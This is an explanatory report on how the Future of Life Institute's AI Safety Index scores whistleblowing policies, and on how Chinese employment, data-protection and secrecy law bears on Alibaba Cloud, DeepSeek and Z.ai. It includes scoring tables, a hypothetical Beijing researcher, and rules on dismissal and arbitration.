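# Whistleblowing criteria in AI safety indices and Chinese employment and secrecy law

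## Whistleblowing, safety indices and the Chinese AI companies they grade

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger learned about from the inside, usually as a current or former employee. An internal report goes to a manager, compliance officer or hotline within the company. An external report goes to a regulator or another official body. Public disclosure means giving the information to the press or the public. A company retaliates if it dismisses, demotes, sues or otherwise harms the person for speaking up. Many companies have a whistleblowing policy, which sets out in writing who may report what, to whom, and how the company will protect people who report.

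Insiders matter in AI because much of the evidence stays inside the company. A developer tests a new model before release, and outsiders later see only the finished product and what the developer chose to write about it. They do not see a test that went badly and was left out of the write-up, or an evaluation that managers cut short to meet a launch date. The Future of Life Institute faced these limits in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies' safety practices (the Index). The institute could not check companies' claims independently and had to assume that their official reports were true. It did not try to grade what companies spend on guarding their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. Employees know such things, but each sees only part of what happens and can be wrong, so good policies protect people who report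 an honest mistake.

Two kinds of contract term can keep employees quiet. A confidentiality clause forbids them to share the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even with information that is true and public. Non-disparagement clauses became a public issue in AI in 2024 because of OpenAI's agreements with departing staff.

A company can also punish people after they speak. In August 2021 an employee of the Chinese technology group Alibaba publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. According to the Future of Life Institute, she had first complained internally and the company had ignored her. Her post spread on Alibaba's internal network and on Chinese social media, and Alibaba fired the manager. In November it fired her too, for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation, and it dismissed ten other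 employees who had publicised the matter inside the company. A vice president who had resigned over the scandal then sued her for defamation. The case did not concern AI safety, but it is the only whistleblowing case that the institute records at the Chinese companies it grades.

### The Index and its graders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from AI. It publishes the Index about twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

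FLI's staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey they send to each company. A panel of seven outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. In summer 2026 the panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company has made public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. FLI rates the quality of the policy on 29 sub-indicators, each scored from 0 to 10, and the panel takes those ratings into account. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, helped with the research.

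FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its worries, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. Those views could make all the grades harsher, but it is harder to see why they would push a Chinese company below a European one. FLI also gave the panel a summary of Chinese regulation for each area so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of voluntary publication.

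Of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received an overall grade of D-, and DeepSeek received an F. The Future of Life Institute advised all three to establish a whistleblower policy and publicise it. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and Z.ai answered it but skipped the questions on whistleblowing.

### Which of the three are on a stock exchange

Stock exchanges impose duties of their own on the companies whose shares they trade, so it matters who is listed.

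Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company that a team from Tsinghua University founded in 2019. It first prepared to list in Shanghai but received no answer from the mainland securities regulator, and its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). It trades under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and was the first major Chinese generative-AI start-up to go public, according to Wang's *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* (2026). In June it announced a plan to raise 15 billion yuan through a second listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). Shareholders approved the plan on 22 June, and by early July the company had finished the coaching that mainland rules require before an application, according to 可杨's *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*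 (2026).

DeepSeek is private, but TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), citing an October Wall Street Journal story, reports that the company is preparing for a possible Shanghai listing in early 2027.

Alibaba Cloud is part of Alibaba Group, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. FLI gave the three Chinese companies credit for only one document, Alibaba Group's code of ethics, and FLI's link to it leads to a filing with the US securities regulator. A private company has no such filings for a grader to find. But a listing does not guarantee credit. Z.ai's shares had been trading for almost five months when FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and FLI found no published policy from the company.

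### The ranks of Chinese legal rules

The Chinese rules on employment, secrecy and reporting come from several bodies and do not carry equal force. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) determines which rules prevail. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the latest amendments, describes this law as semi-constitutional.

| Kind of rule | Issuer | Force |
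|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee | Below only the Constitution. Only a law can create crimes and set their punishments |
| State Council regulation (also "administrative regulation") | The State Council, China's cabinet | Below laws, above departmental rules and local regulations |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or national agency | Below laws and State Council regulations, equal to other departmental rules |
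| Judicial interpretation | The Supreme People's Court or the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the top prosecutor's office) | Settles how courts or prosecutors apply a provision of a law, and must keep to that law's purpose |
| Guidance | Various government and expert bodies | Not binding |

When rules of different rank conflict, the higher-ranking one applies. If a ministry issued a rule inviting AI engineers to send it evidence of dangerous models, but a law forbade them to pass on some of that evidence, the ban would still apply. Rank can also protect employees. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not reduce people's rights or add to their duties without grounds in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. If a law lets people report something to the authorities, a ministry cannot take that right away on its own initiative. The State Council can change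 or annul a departmental rule it finds inappropriate, and the Standing Committee can annul a State Council regulation that contravenes a law.

Conflicts between rules of the same rank are harder to resolve. If the same body made both rules, the specific rule prevails over the general one, and the newer over the older. These principles conflict when a new general law contradicts an old specific one. If it is unclear which law applies, the Standing Committee decides. The State Council resolves conflicts between departmental rules.

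This matters for whistleblowers because the Standing Committee passed all of China's main statutes on employment contracts, trade secrets, state secrets and data security, so none of them outranks the others. An engineer who relies on one statute to justify a report cannot claim that it outranks the secrecy duty in another. Her lawyer would have to argue that the provision she relies on is more specific or more recent, or that the two do not conflict.

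Judicial interpretations explain laws rather than compete with them, so they fall slightly outside this hierarchy. Only the top court and the top prosecutor's office may issue them. For a dismissed employee, they can matter more than the text of the law because judges follow them in deciding cases.

China has issued a lot of AI guidance that is easy to mistake for law. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, for example, encourages companies to share information about AI risks and vulnerabilities, but it is not legally binding. The Interim Measures on generative AI, a departmental rule of 2023, are binding, and Article 14 requires a provider that discovers unlawful AI-generated content to remove it, correct the model where necessary and report to the authorities. Neither document is about whistleblowers, and the Interim Measures place the duty to report on the company, not its staff.

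A company's own whistleblowing policy is a promise to its staff, not part of the hierarchy of legal rules. The company may promise more than the law requires, as long as no binding rule forbids what it promises.

### A researcher in Beijing

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at an AI lab in Beijing works on a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or copying themselves to other computers without human help. The lab's next model shows dangerous capabilities in several tests. Managers withhold the results from everyone outside the company, including the authorities, and release the model on schedule. The researcher learns of this afterwards from a colleague. She has seen the results, she signed a confidentiality clause when she joined, and she honestly believes that the model is dangerous, though she cannot be certain.

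She could write to the lab's compliance officer, if it has one. She could take the results to a government agency, but she would need to know which agency handles such matters and whether the results count as a trade secret or even a state secret. Or she could call a journalist. Each option carries more legal risk than the one before, and she could lose her job over any of them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a situation close to hers in mind. One sub-indicator credits companies that protect staff who report the suppression of safety test results. Others reward policies that tell employees how to reach outside authorities, or that protect responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed. To score well, the lab would have to make her these promises in writing, where FLI could see them.

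DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0 out of 10 on the quality of their policies, and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.5. These scores alone don't show whether Chinese law prevents a good score. Mistral also scored 0.5, and it is based in the European Union, whose whistleblowing directive is one of the standards from which FLI drew its criteria, so a company can score close to zero without Chinese law being the cause. Chinese law may still limit what a policy can promise. The precedence of law over company policy doesn't stop the Beijing lab from naming an independent person to receive reports, but a promise to protect the researcher if she gives test results to a newspaper could conflict with secrecy laws that no company policy can override.

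## How the whistleblowing criteria are scored

A score of 0 could mean that a company has a bad whistleblowing policy, has no policy, or has never disclosed its policy to outsiders. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how FLI applies the Index's three whistleblowing indicators. Only the indicator for policy quality produces a score from 0 to 10.

### What a company makes public

The transparency indicator has three tiers. A company is on the lowest tier if it has published none of its whistleblowing policy, and on the middle tier if it has published only parts, such as a passage on reporting in its code of conduct. A company on the top tier has published the whole policy, including how it handles a report, and anyone can read it without paying or logging in.

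Within the top tier, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also checks whether outsiders can review the details of a policy or are repeatedly referred to internal documents they cannot open. It looks for outcome data as well: how many reports came in and on what topics, what the company did about them, how often people appealed, and whether staff know and trust the system. FLI names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that publish whistleblowing statistics every year.

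In the Summer 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute placed OpenAI in the top tier; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the middle tier; and DeepSeek and Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) in the lowest. Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of its safety framework, and also has a broader internal policy. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only two of the nine companies with a public whistleblowing policy.

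### The 29 sub-indicators

FLI took most of its criteria for the quality of a policy from three documents: ISO 37002, a 2021 standard for whistleblowing systems from the International Organization for Standardization; the International Chamber of Commerce's ICC Guidelines; and the 2019 EU Whistleblowing Directive. FLI added its own items on AI safety.

The 29 sub-indicators fall into five groups: reporting channels (8), protections (7), investigation (5), governance of the reporting system (5) and AI safety (4). FLI bases each rating on public documents and the company's survey answers, and gives 0 where it has no information. The table compares Alibaba Cloud's Summer 2026 ratings with the best rating that any of the nine companies received. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0 on every line.

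| Group | What FLI looks for | Alibaba Cloud | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Coverage of current, former and prospective staff, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help a reporter | 2 | 10 |
| Channels | A policy that everyone it covers can easily find | 2 | 10 |
| Channels | Clear information on external reports and legal protections, and a right to make an external report without going through the company | 0 | 10 |
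| Channels | Several ways to report internally, including in writing, orally and in person | 2 | 10 |
| Channels | Fully anonymous reports, with secure two-way contact between reporter and investigator | 0 | 10 |
| Channels | A channel that an outside service provider runs | 0 | 10 |
| Channels | A separate channel for reports about senior executives or board members | 0 | 10 |
| Channels | A broad but clear scope, covering at least breaches of the law and of the code of conduct | 7 | 10 |
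| Protections | Strict confidentiality for the reporter and for third parties in the report | 0 | 10 |
| Protections | Protection for responsible disclosure to the media if internal and regulatory channels have failed, or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest | 0 | 10 |
| Protections | A ban on retaliation, with specific examples | 2 | 10 |
| Protections | Checks for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation | 0 | 0 |
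| Protections | A statement that confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses cannot prevent safety reports | 0 | 9 |
| Protections | A good-faith standard that protects honest mistakes | 0 | 10 |
| Protections | Protection for staff who receive, investigate or support reports | 0 | 10 |
| Investigation | An independent person or department to receive reports, ideally attached to the board | 2 | 8 |
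| Investigation | Written confirmation of a report within 7 days | 0 | 10 |
| Investigation | Feedback to the reporter within 3 months | 0 | 10 |
| Investigation | Independent investigators with enough resources and expertise in AI safety | 0 | 10 |
| Investigation | A right to appeal to an independent body or board committee | 0 | 5 |
| System governance | Regular measurement of outcomes, delays, appeals, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction | 0 | 0 |
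| System governance | Rules on how long the company keeps reports and how it deletes them | 0 | 0 |
| System governance | A secure case-management system with an audit trail | 0 | 0 |
| System governance | Regular training for all staff, with special training for managers and investigators | 0 | 10 |
| System governance | Regular outside audit and certification | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety | Protection for reporting breaches of safety frameworks and public safety commitments | 0 | 10 |
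| AI safety | Protection for reporting AI risks to regulators and outside AI safety bodies | 0 | 10 |
| AI safety | Protection for reporting deception of evaluators, regulators or the public, or the suppression of safety test results | 0 | 10 |
| AI safety | Protection for reporting poor risk management or cybersecurity, or pressure to release a model despite the risk | 0 | 10 |

At least one company scored 8 or more on 23 of the 29 lines, so most of the criteria describe things that some AI company already has or says it has. No company scored anything on five of the lines.

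Chinese secrecy law is most likely to matter for the criteria on external reports, disclosure to the media, exceptions to confidentiality clauses, and reports to outside AI safety bodies, because these concern information leaving the company. Most of the other criteria concern internal procedure, such as who opens a report and how soon they reply.

### From 29 ratings to one score

The overall score is the mean of the five group means. In Summer 2026 Anthropic averaged 8.25 on channels, 7 on protections, 3 on investigation, 0 on system governance and 10 on AI safety:

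(8.25 + 7 + 3 + 0 + 10) ÷ 5 = 5.65

FLI published this as 5.7.

The groups count equally but differ in size, so a sub-indicator in a smaller group carries more weight. Full marks on one AI safety sub-indicator add 0.5 to the overall score (10 ÷ 4 ÷ 5). The figure is 0.4 for one on investigation or system governance, about 0.29 for one on protection, and 0.25 for one on channels (10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5).

Under this scoring, a company with no policy could earn 2.0, four times Alibaba Cloud's score, by publishing a single page that promises to protect anyone who reports the four AI safety matters in the table. It would not need a hotline, an investigator or a deadline. Setting up all eight reporting channels perfectly would earn the same 2.0 but take much more work.

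The next table gives the overall scores from the three editions relevant to the comparison. The group scores are FLI's rounded figures, listed in the order channels, protections, investigation, system governance and AI safety. The last column gives the letter grade for the whole governance area.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Group scores, Summer 2026 | Governance grade, Summer 2026 |
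|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8, 7, 3, 0, 10 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6, 8, 5, 0, 9 | C- |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8, 7, 6, 0, 6 | C |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7, 6, 2, 2, 8 | D+ |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not covered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | D- |
| Mistral | not covered | not covered | 0.5 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | F |
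| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | F |
| ISO 37002 | 8.35 | – | – | – | – |

The last row is a benchmark, the ISO standard itself, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) scored in Summer 2025 as if it were a company's policy. The standard got 8.35. This is the mean of only four groups, because FLI did not apply the AI safety group to it. It lost the most points on protection for disclosure to the media and on outside certification (3 each) and on appeals (4). If a company copied the standard and earned nothing for AI safety, the five-group formula would give it about 6.7, which is still higher than all nine companies' scores.

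### How far to trust the small differences

Three of the published scores for Summer 2026 do not match the ratings they are based on. Google DeepMind's 29 ratings average 5.8, but its published score is 5.6. xAI's average is 1.2 and its published score is 1.0, while Mistral's are 0.1 and 0.5. The first two discrepancies probably come from figures left over from Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition. xAI's group scores have not changed since then, although several of its individual ratings have. Google DeepMind's group score for AI safety is also still 9, although it now has 10 on all four items. Mistral's group scores are identical to Alibaba Cloud's, which looks like a copying error.

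The correction matters for the comparison with China. Mistral, the leading European company, scored on only two items, with 2 points for anonymous reporting and 2 for the scope of its policy. On the ratings themselves, Alibaba Cloud did better than Mistral, though both are close to the bottom.

The ratings are also somewhat noisy. In FLI's 2026 survey, Google DeepMind said its whistleblowing policy had not changed since the year before. Yet its rating for anonymous reporting fell from 10 to 0, its rating for confidentiality rose from 2 to 8, and its overall score rose by 0.7. OpenAI and Meta also fell from 10 to 0 on anonymous reporting, which suggests that FLI read that criterion more strictly. A gap of half a point between two companies is therefore weak evidence that one has a better policy. The zeros for DeepSeek and Z.ai do not depend on how FLI read a policy, since it had no document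 or survey answer to interpret.

xAI's small lead over the Chinese companies comes largely from talking to FLI. It has no public policy and did not answer the 2026 survey, but FLI carried over its answers from 2025. These earned it 10 for protecting honest mistakes and 9 for offering several ways to report. Alibaba Cloud has never had survey answers for FLI to count, so its points come from Alibaba Group's code of ethics alone.

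### Points for answering the survey

FLI's survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing, mostly multiple choice. Companies indicate which concerns their policy covers, whom it protects, whether investigators can act without management's approval, how quickly the company replies, and which forms of retaliation it forbids. One question on confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses offers four answers, ranging from having no clauses that could deter safety disclosures to having such clauses and enforcing them.

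A company can earn most of its points by completing the survey, without publishing its policy. Google DeepMind's score rose from 1.54 to 4.9 in the edition for which it completed the survey. Meta's rose from 2.2 to 4.7 when it did the same, two editions later than OpenAI. Neither company had published its full policy. Some of the increase may be noise, but a change in interpretation alone is unlikely to produce gains of 3.4 and 2.5 points.

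This helps distinguish the effects of law from those of company choice. A Chinese company with a decent internal policy could raise its score by describing it in the survey. Z.ai received the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section. However, FLI publishes the full answers after grading, so a company cannot use the survey to raise its score while keeping the contents of its policy private.

The survey requires companies whose policies differ by country to answer for the policy that covers most of their management, researchers and engineers in frontier AI. If most of those people work in China, a company cannot score well by describing generous rules for an office in Singapore or California.

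### Reporting culture and track record

The third indicator covers what happens in practice. FLI looks at documented whistleblowing cases, the use of confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, and what leaders say about internal critics. It also considers leaks, departures over safety, and independent evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak.

Under FLI's description of best practice, a company should have at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the last 24 months. It should also promise publicly not to enforce old confidentiality agreements on safety topics, and its leaders should praise internal critics. FLI's evidence on the nine companies includes no staff survey of this kind.

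Evidence from the last 24 months counts double, to reward companies that reform. Alibaba's dismissal of an employee in 2021 therefore carries half the weight of a recent case. More recently, Meta began arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, under a non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency ruling forbids her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

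FLI found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or disputes over confidentiality agreements at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. This could mean that staff had no reason to complain, or that they complained without anyone outside hearing of it. Some panel members found little to evaluate, while others noted the lack of reported incidents in the companies' favour.

### How reviewers turn evidence into a grade

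No formula links the 0 to 10 score to the company's grade. Panel members receive the evidence on all four governance indicators, the fourth of which is the company's legal structure, and each gives a single letter grade for the area. FLI sets no fixed weights, so one reviewer may care most about written policies and another about how a company has treated critics. Reviewers grade only the areas in which they have expertise.

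FLI gives reviewers a common scale. An A means clear, enforceable accountability with strong whistleblowing, legal and oversight systems. A C means basic mechanisms that are unclear or that the company applies inconsistently. An F means no credible accountability framework. FLI converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them across reviewers. A company's overall grade is the average of its scores in the six areas.

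The policy score and the governance grade are only loosely connected. Google DeepMind scored slightly higher than OpenAI on policy quality but received a lower governance grade, and reviewers mentioned its retaliation complaints and employees' dissent over military contracts. Meta received a D+, and reviewers said its enforcement of the non-disparagement agreement had lowered the grade. xAI had a higher policy score than Alibaba Cloud but received an F, while Alibaba Cloud received a D-.

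The Chinese companies' governance grades have also changed while their policy scores stayed the same. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell from D to F, and Alibaba Cloud fell from D+ to D-. Two panel members left and one joined in that time, which may account for some of the fall, or reviewers may have become less patient with companies that had published nothing new.

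A better whistleblowing policy would have a modest effect on a company's overall score. If new rules raised Z.ai's governance score from 0 to 2.0 (a C), its overall score would rise from 0.88 to about 1.2, and its overall grade from D- to D.

### The American and European rules beside the criteria

FLI gives reviewers some legal background for each area. For whistleblowing, it cites two American state acts with nearly the same provisions, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. Both protect covered employees of frontier AI developers from retaliation for reporting to the authorities that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

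The two acts also require the developer to provide an internal channel through which covered employees can raise such concerns anonymously and in good faith. The developer must then update the employee every month on the investigation and what it has done in response. This is stricter than FLI's criterion, which allows three months.

FLI cites Measure 8.3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily. The measure's examples of a healthy risk culture include informing workers about the whistleblower protection policy every year and making the policy readily available to them, for instance on the company's website. In the Winter 2025 edition of its index, FLI suggested that all three Chinese companies consider signing the code.

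For China, FLI told reviewers that the country has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety.

FLI supplies these rules as context, not as grading thresholds. It rates what a company has written down or told FLI, so a company gets little credit for a legal duty until it puts that duty into its policy. Anthropic, for example, scored 0 on giving feedback within three months, even though SB 53 requires monthly updates. Likewise, a Chinese company would get points for the protections Chinese law gives its staff only if it told them about those protections. One of the channel items gives points for a policy that explains employees' legal protections or links to them.

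### Newer editions and other ratings

In early December 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed Summer 2026 as the current edition of the Index.

Other organisations also rate AI companies, but FLI uses their work for parts of the Index other than whistleblowing. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, and FLI borrows its criteria for that area. The criteria include whether a company has a safety-oriented culture, which is closely related to whether staff can speak up. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, tracks what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, and FLI uses its list of technical safety research.

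The rating closest to FLI's comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helped with the Index. AIWI's *AI Companies* sorts companies by transparency alone. A Level 0 company has disclosed little more than that a policy exists. Level 1 requires publishing the policy, including its scope, channels, investigation procedures and protections. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company.

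AIWI rates OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, but no Chinese companies. It places only OpenAI at Level 1 and no company at Level 2. Its entry for Anthropic appears to predate the whistleblowing policy Anthropic has since published. WIN (2025), a whistleblowing network that backs the campaign, dates the launch to 30 July 2025, when OpenAI was the only frontier company with a public whistleblowing policy.

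Level 2 is unusual in AI but not in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI also argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their policies, because these contain procedures and legal guarantees rather than trade secrets. This is persuasive for the policy document itself. A page that lists a compliance officer and a seven-day deadline for replies reveals nothing about how a model works, and a Chinese company would probably not break any secrecy rule by putting it online.

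## Company reporting rules and protection from dismissal under Chinese labour law

China has no general law requiring private companies to set up a whistleblowing system, and an ordinary company faces no penalty for not having one, according to *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in China*, a guide by the international law firm CMS. World Law Group's *2024 WLG Whistleblower Guide* (2025) identifies publicly listed companies and centrally administered state-owned enterprises as exceptions. Every employer must also have a channel for sexual harassment complaints, according to the Beijing law firm Lantai's chapter on China in Chambers' legal guide *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026).

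A private lab such as DeepSeek may therefore choose not to have a policy on AI safety reports. If it wants one, it can design it largely as it likes. World Law Group knows of no ban on hiring an outside firm to run the hotline, and CMS knows of no ban on group companies in different countries sharing one system. The law permits anonymous reports, and Chambers adds that nobody may reject a report solely because it is anonymous. Labour law therefore does not explain why the Chinese companies score zero on the Index's items for anonymous reports and externally run channels.

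### How a company makes its policy binding

A company that wants to enforce its policy has to adopt it through the procedure in Article 4 of the Labor Contract Law, the main statute on employment contracts. China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 covers company rules that directly affect employees' vital interests, such as those on pay, working hours, safety, training and labour discipline.

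To adopt such a rule, the company first presents a draft to all its staff or to the employee congress, an assembly of staff representatives, for discussion and proposals. It then finalises the text in consultation with the trade union or employee representatives "on an equal footing". Finally, it publishes the rule or informs the staff of it. Article 4 does not specify what happens if the two sides cannot agree.

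CMS answers "no" on whether a company must involve employees when it sets up a whistleblowing system. This is defensible for a bare reporting channel, because a notice giving a hotline number and a compliance officer's name hardly affects anyone's vital interests. But a policy that scored well on the Index would also punish managers who retaliate, set a standard for punishing false reports, and probably require staff to co-operate with investigators. These are matters of labour discipline, which Article 4 expressly covers. Chambers likewise says that rules directly affecting employees' interests need consultation and disclosure to take legal effect. A lab that relied on CMS's one-word answer for a full policy would be taking a risk.

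If a lab adopts a whistleblowing policy without consulting its staff, some of the risk falls on the employees the policy should protect. Suppose a manager demotes an engineer for reporting a safety problem, and the lab dismisses the manager under its new ban on retaliation. If the manager challenges his dismissal, the lab has to prove that it adopted the ban validly. Without the consultation, he may win and return to his post.

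Courts do not all treat this defect as fatal. In *完美反转!胜利不只属于阿里巴巴*, a commentary on a dismissal at Alibaba, the law firm Guantao quotes 2009 guidance from Shanghai's high court that an employer whose rules are invalid can still hold an employee responsible for breaching contractual duties. The firm describes Beijing's courts as stricter with employers.

Properly adopted rules also bind the company. According to Chambers, an employer that ignores its own procedures may lose a dismissal case even if it proves the misconduct. A company can therefore use its rules to give whistleblowers protection that the statute lacks. For example, if a lab's policy required a board committee to review any proposed dismissal of someone who had made a report, that person could challenge a dismissal made without the review.

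Article 4 requires a company to notify only its employees, so it can comply fully with a policy that FLI never sees. The article does not prohibit the company from also publishing the policy on its website.

### Personal data in reports and investigations

China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to the personal data in whistleblower reports, which nearly always includes the names of the reporter and the accused, and often those of colleagues who witnessed the events. According to CMS, the law has no special rules for whistleblowing systems. Chambers adds that it has no exemption for internal investigations.

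A company may process only the data it needs for a defined and lawful purpose. It does not always need an employee's separate consent if the processing is necessary for managing staff and is based on properly adopted company rules. The consultation under Article 4 therefore matters here too, because a lab without a valid policy has a weaker basis for opening a case file.

Investigators may review relevant data on company systems, including work email and system logs. They generally need the owner's voluntary consent to examine personal phones or private accounts. If investigators collect evidence unlawfully, a tribunal may exclude it.

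The Chambers guide classes information about suspected crimes as sensitive data, along with health and biometric data. A company may process such data only where strictly necessary and, in principle, with the person's separate and explicit consent. This is a problem for whistleblowing systems because a manager accused of fraud is unlikely to consent to a file about it, and the guide does not offer a solution. According to the guide, once an investigation uncovers a suspected crime, the company must report it promptly to the authorities and may not settle the matter internally.

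The reporter and the accused manager can each ask to see their own data, including records of their interviews. The manager could therefore request material from the file, but the company may redact it to protect other people's data, its business secrets or the investigation, and does not have to give anyone the full report. The reporter has no statutory right to detailed findings and usually learns only whether the company substantiated the allegation and took action. FLI's feedback criterion requires little more than this within three months, so a company could commit to meeting it without disclosing anything about the accused.

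Privacy law supports the Index's criterion on confidentiality. World Law Group lists the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law and the criminal offence of infringing citizens' personal information among the provisions that protect a whistleblower's identity. Someone who improperly reveals it can face civil, administrative or criminal liability. Legal proceedings, national security or a serious threat to public safety may still require disclosure, so a careful policy would promise confidentiality except where the law requires otherwise.

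An outsourced or global hotline needs more preparation. The outside firm may use the data only within the scope the company sets, and access and retention are strictly limited. If the hotline's servers are abroad, the rules on exporting personal data also apply, and nobody may give investigation data stored in China to a foreign authority without approval from Chinese authorities. These duties make a hotline more expensive, but they also give a company reason to adopt written rules on who can open a file and when to delete it. None of the nine companies in the Index earned any points for such rules.

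### The permitted grounds for dismissal

Suppose the researcher in Beijing from the earlier example reports the withheld test results to her lab's compliance officer. Nothing happens, so she describes the results on the company's internal forum, and the lab now wants to dismiss her.

Under Chinese law, an employer cannot dismiss someone at will. It needs one of the grounds in the Labor Contract Law, and the cost and procedure depend on which ground it uses.

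| Route | What the company must show | Notice and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Article 36) | The employee's consent | Severance if the company proposed it |
| Fault (Article 39) | One of six grounds, including a serious breach of company rules | No notice or severance |
| No fault (Article 40) | Long illness, continued incompetence after training or a new post, or a major change of circumstances | 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, plus severance |
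| Mass redundancy (Article 41) | Bankruptcy reorganisation, serious difficulties or similar business reasons | 30 days' notice to the union or staff, plus severance |
| Expiry (Article 44) | The end of a fixed-term contract | Severance, unless the employee refuses equal or better terms |

For a whistleblower, the most dangerous ground for dismissal is a serious breach of company rules, because the company writes the rules and the Labor Contract Law does not define "serious". If the lab's code of conduct classes any unauthorised post about test results as a serious breach, the lab can argue that the researcher's post justifies dismissal. Article 39 also allows dismissal for serious neglect of duty that causes major losses and for criminal liability, though Chambers notes that suspicion or detention alone is not enough.

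A lab may find it easier to wait than to dismiss an employee who has reported a concern. If she is on her first fixed-term contract, the lab can let it expire and pay ordinary severance without accusing her of anything. After two consecutive fixed-term contracts, Article 14 of the Labour Contract Law generally entitles her to an open-ended one, so the lab can no longer rely on expiry. New recruits have even less protection, since a company can dismiss them during probation, which lasts up to six months, by proving that they do not meet the hiring requirements.

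If the lab dismisses her for fault, it must tell her the facts and rules it relies on and let her respond. It must also give the trade union its reasons in advance. Under Article 43, the union can demand a correction if the dismissal would break the law or the contract. The lab must consider the union's opinion and reply in writing, but the union cannot veto the dismissal. The lab may lose the right to dismiss her if it waits too long after learning of the breach.

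### Arbitration, proof and remedies

A dismissed employee goes to a labour dispute arbitration committee before going to court. The Labor Law, an older and more general statute, sets out this procedure (*Labor Law of the People's Republic of China*, 1994, reproduced by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China). The committee has members from the government's labour department, the trade union and employers, and is chaired by the labour department's representative. A party that rejects the award has 15 days to sue.

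The company carries most of the burden of proof. It has to prove the facts behind the dismissal, that the rule it applied was valid, and that it followed the procedure. The standard is a high degree of probability, according to Chambers, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden loses. The researcher does not have to prove that the company retaliated.

Chinese courts examine the reasons companies give for dismissing workers. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) describes a case in which a Hangzhou company replaced a senior tech worker with AI. The city's intermediate court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. The company's reasons did not amount to downsizing or operating difficulties, nor did they make it impossible to continue the contract. The worker was not a whistleblower, but the same scrutiny would help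 a whistleblower whose employer invented a redundancy to dismiss them.

Protection from dismissal would help a whistleblower less if she had really broken a rule. If her lab dismissed her for copying test results to her own laptop, the tribunal would ask whether she had copied them and how serious that was under the lab's rules. If the lab proved a serious breach, she could lose even if the lab would have overlooked the same act by a colleague who had kept quiet. A law made for whistleblowers would direct the tribunal to consider the employer's motive.

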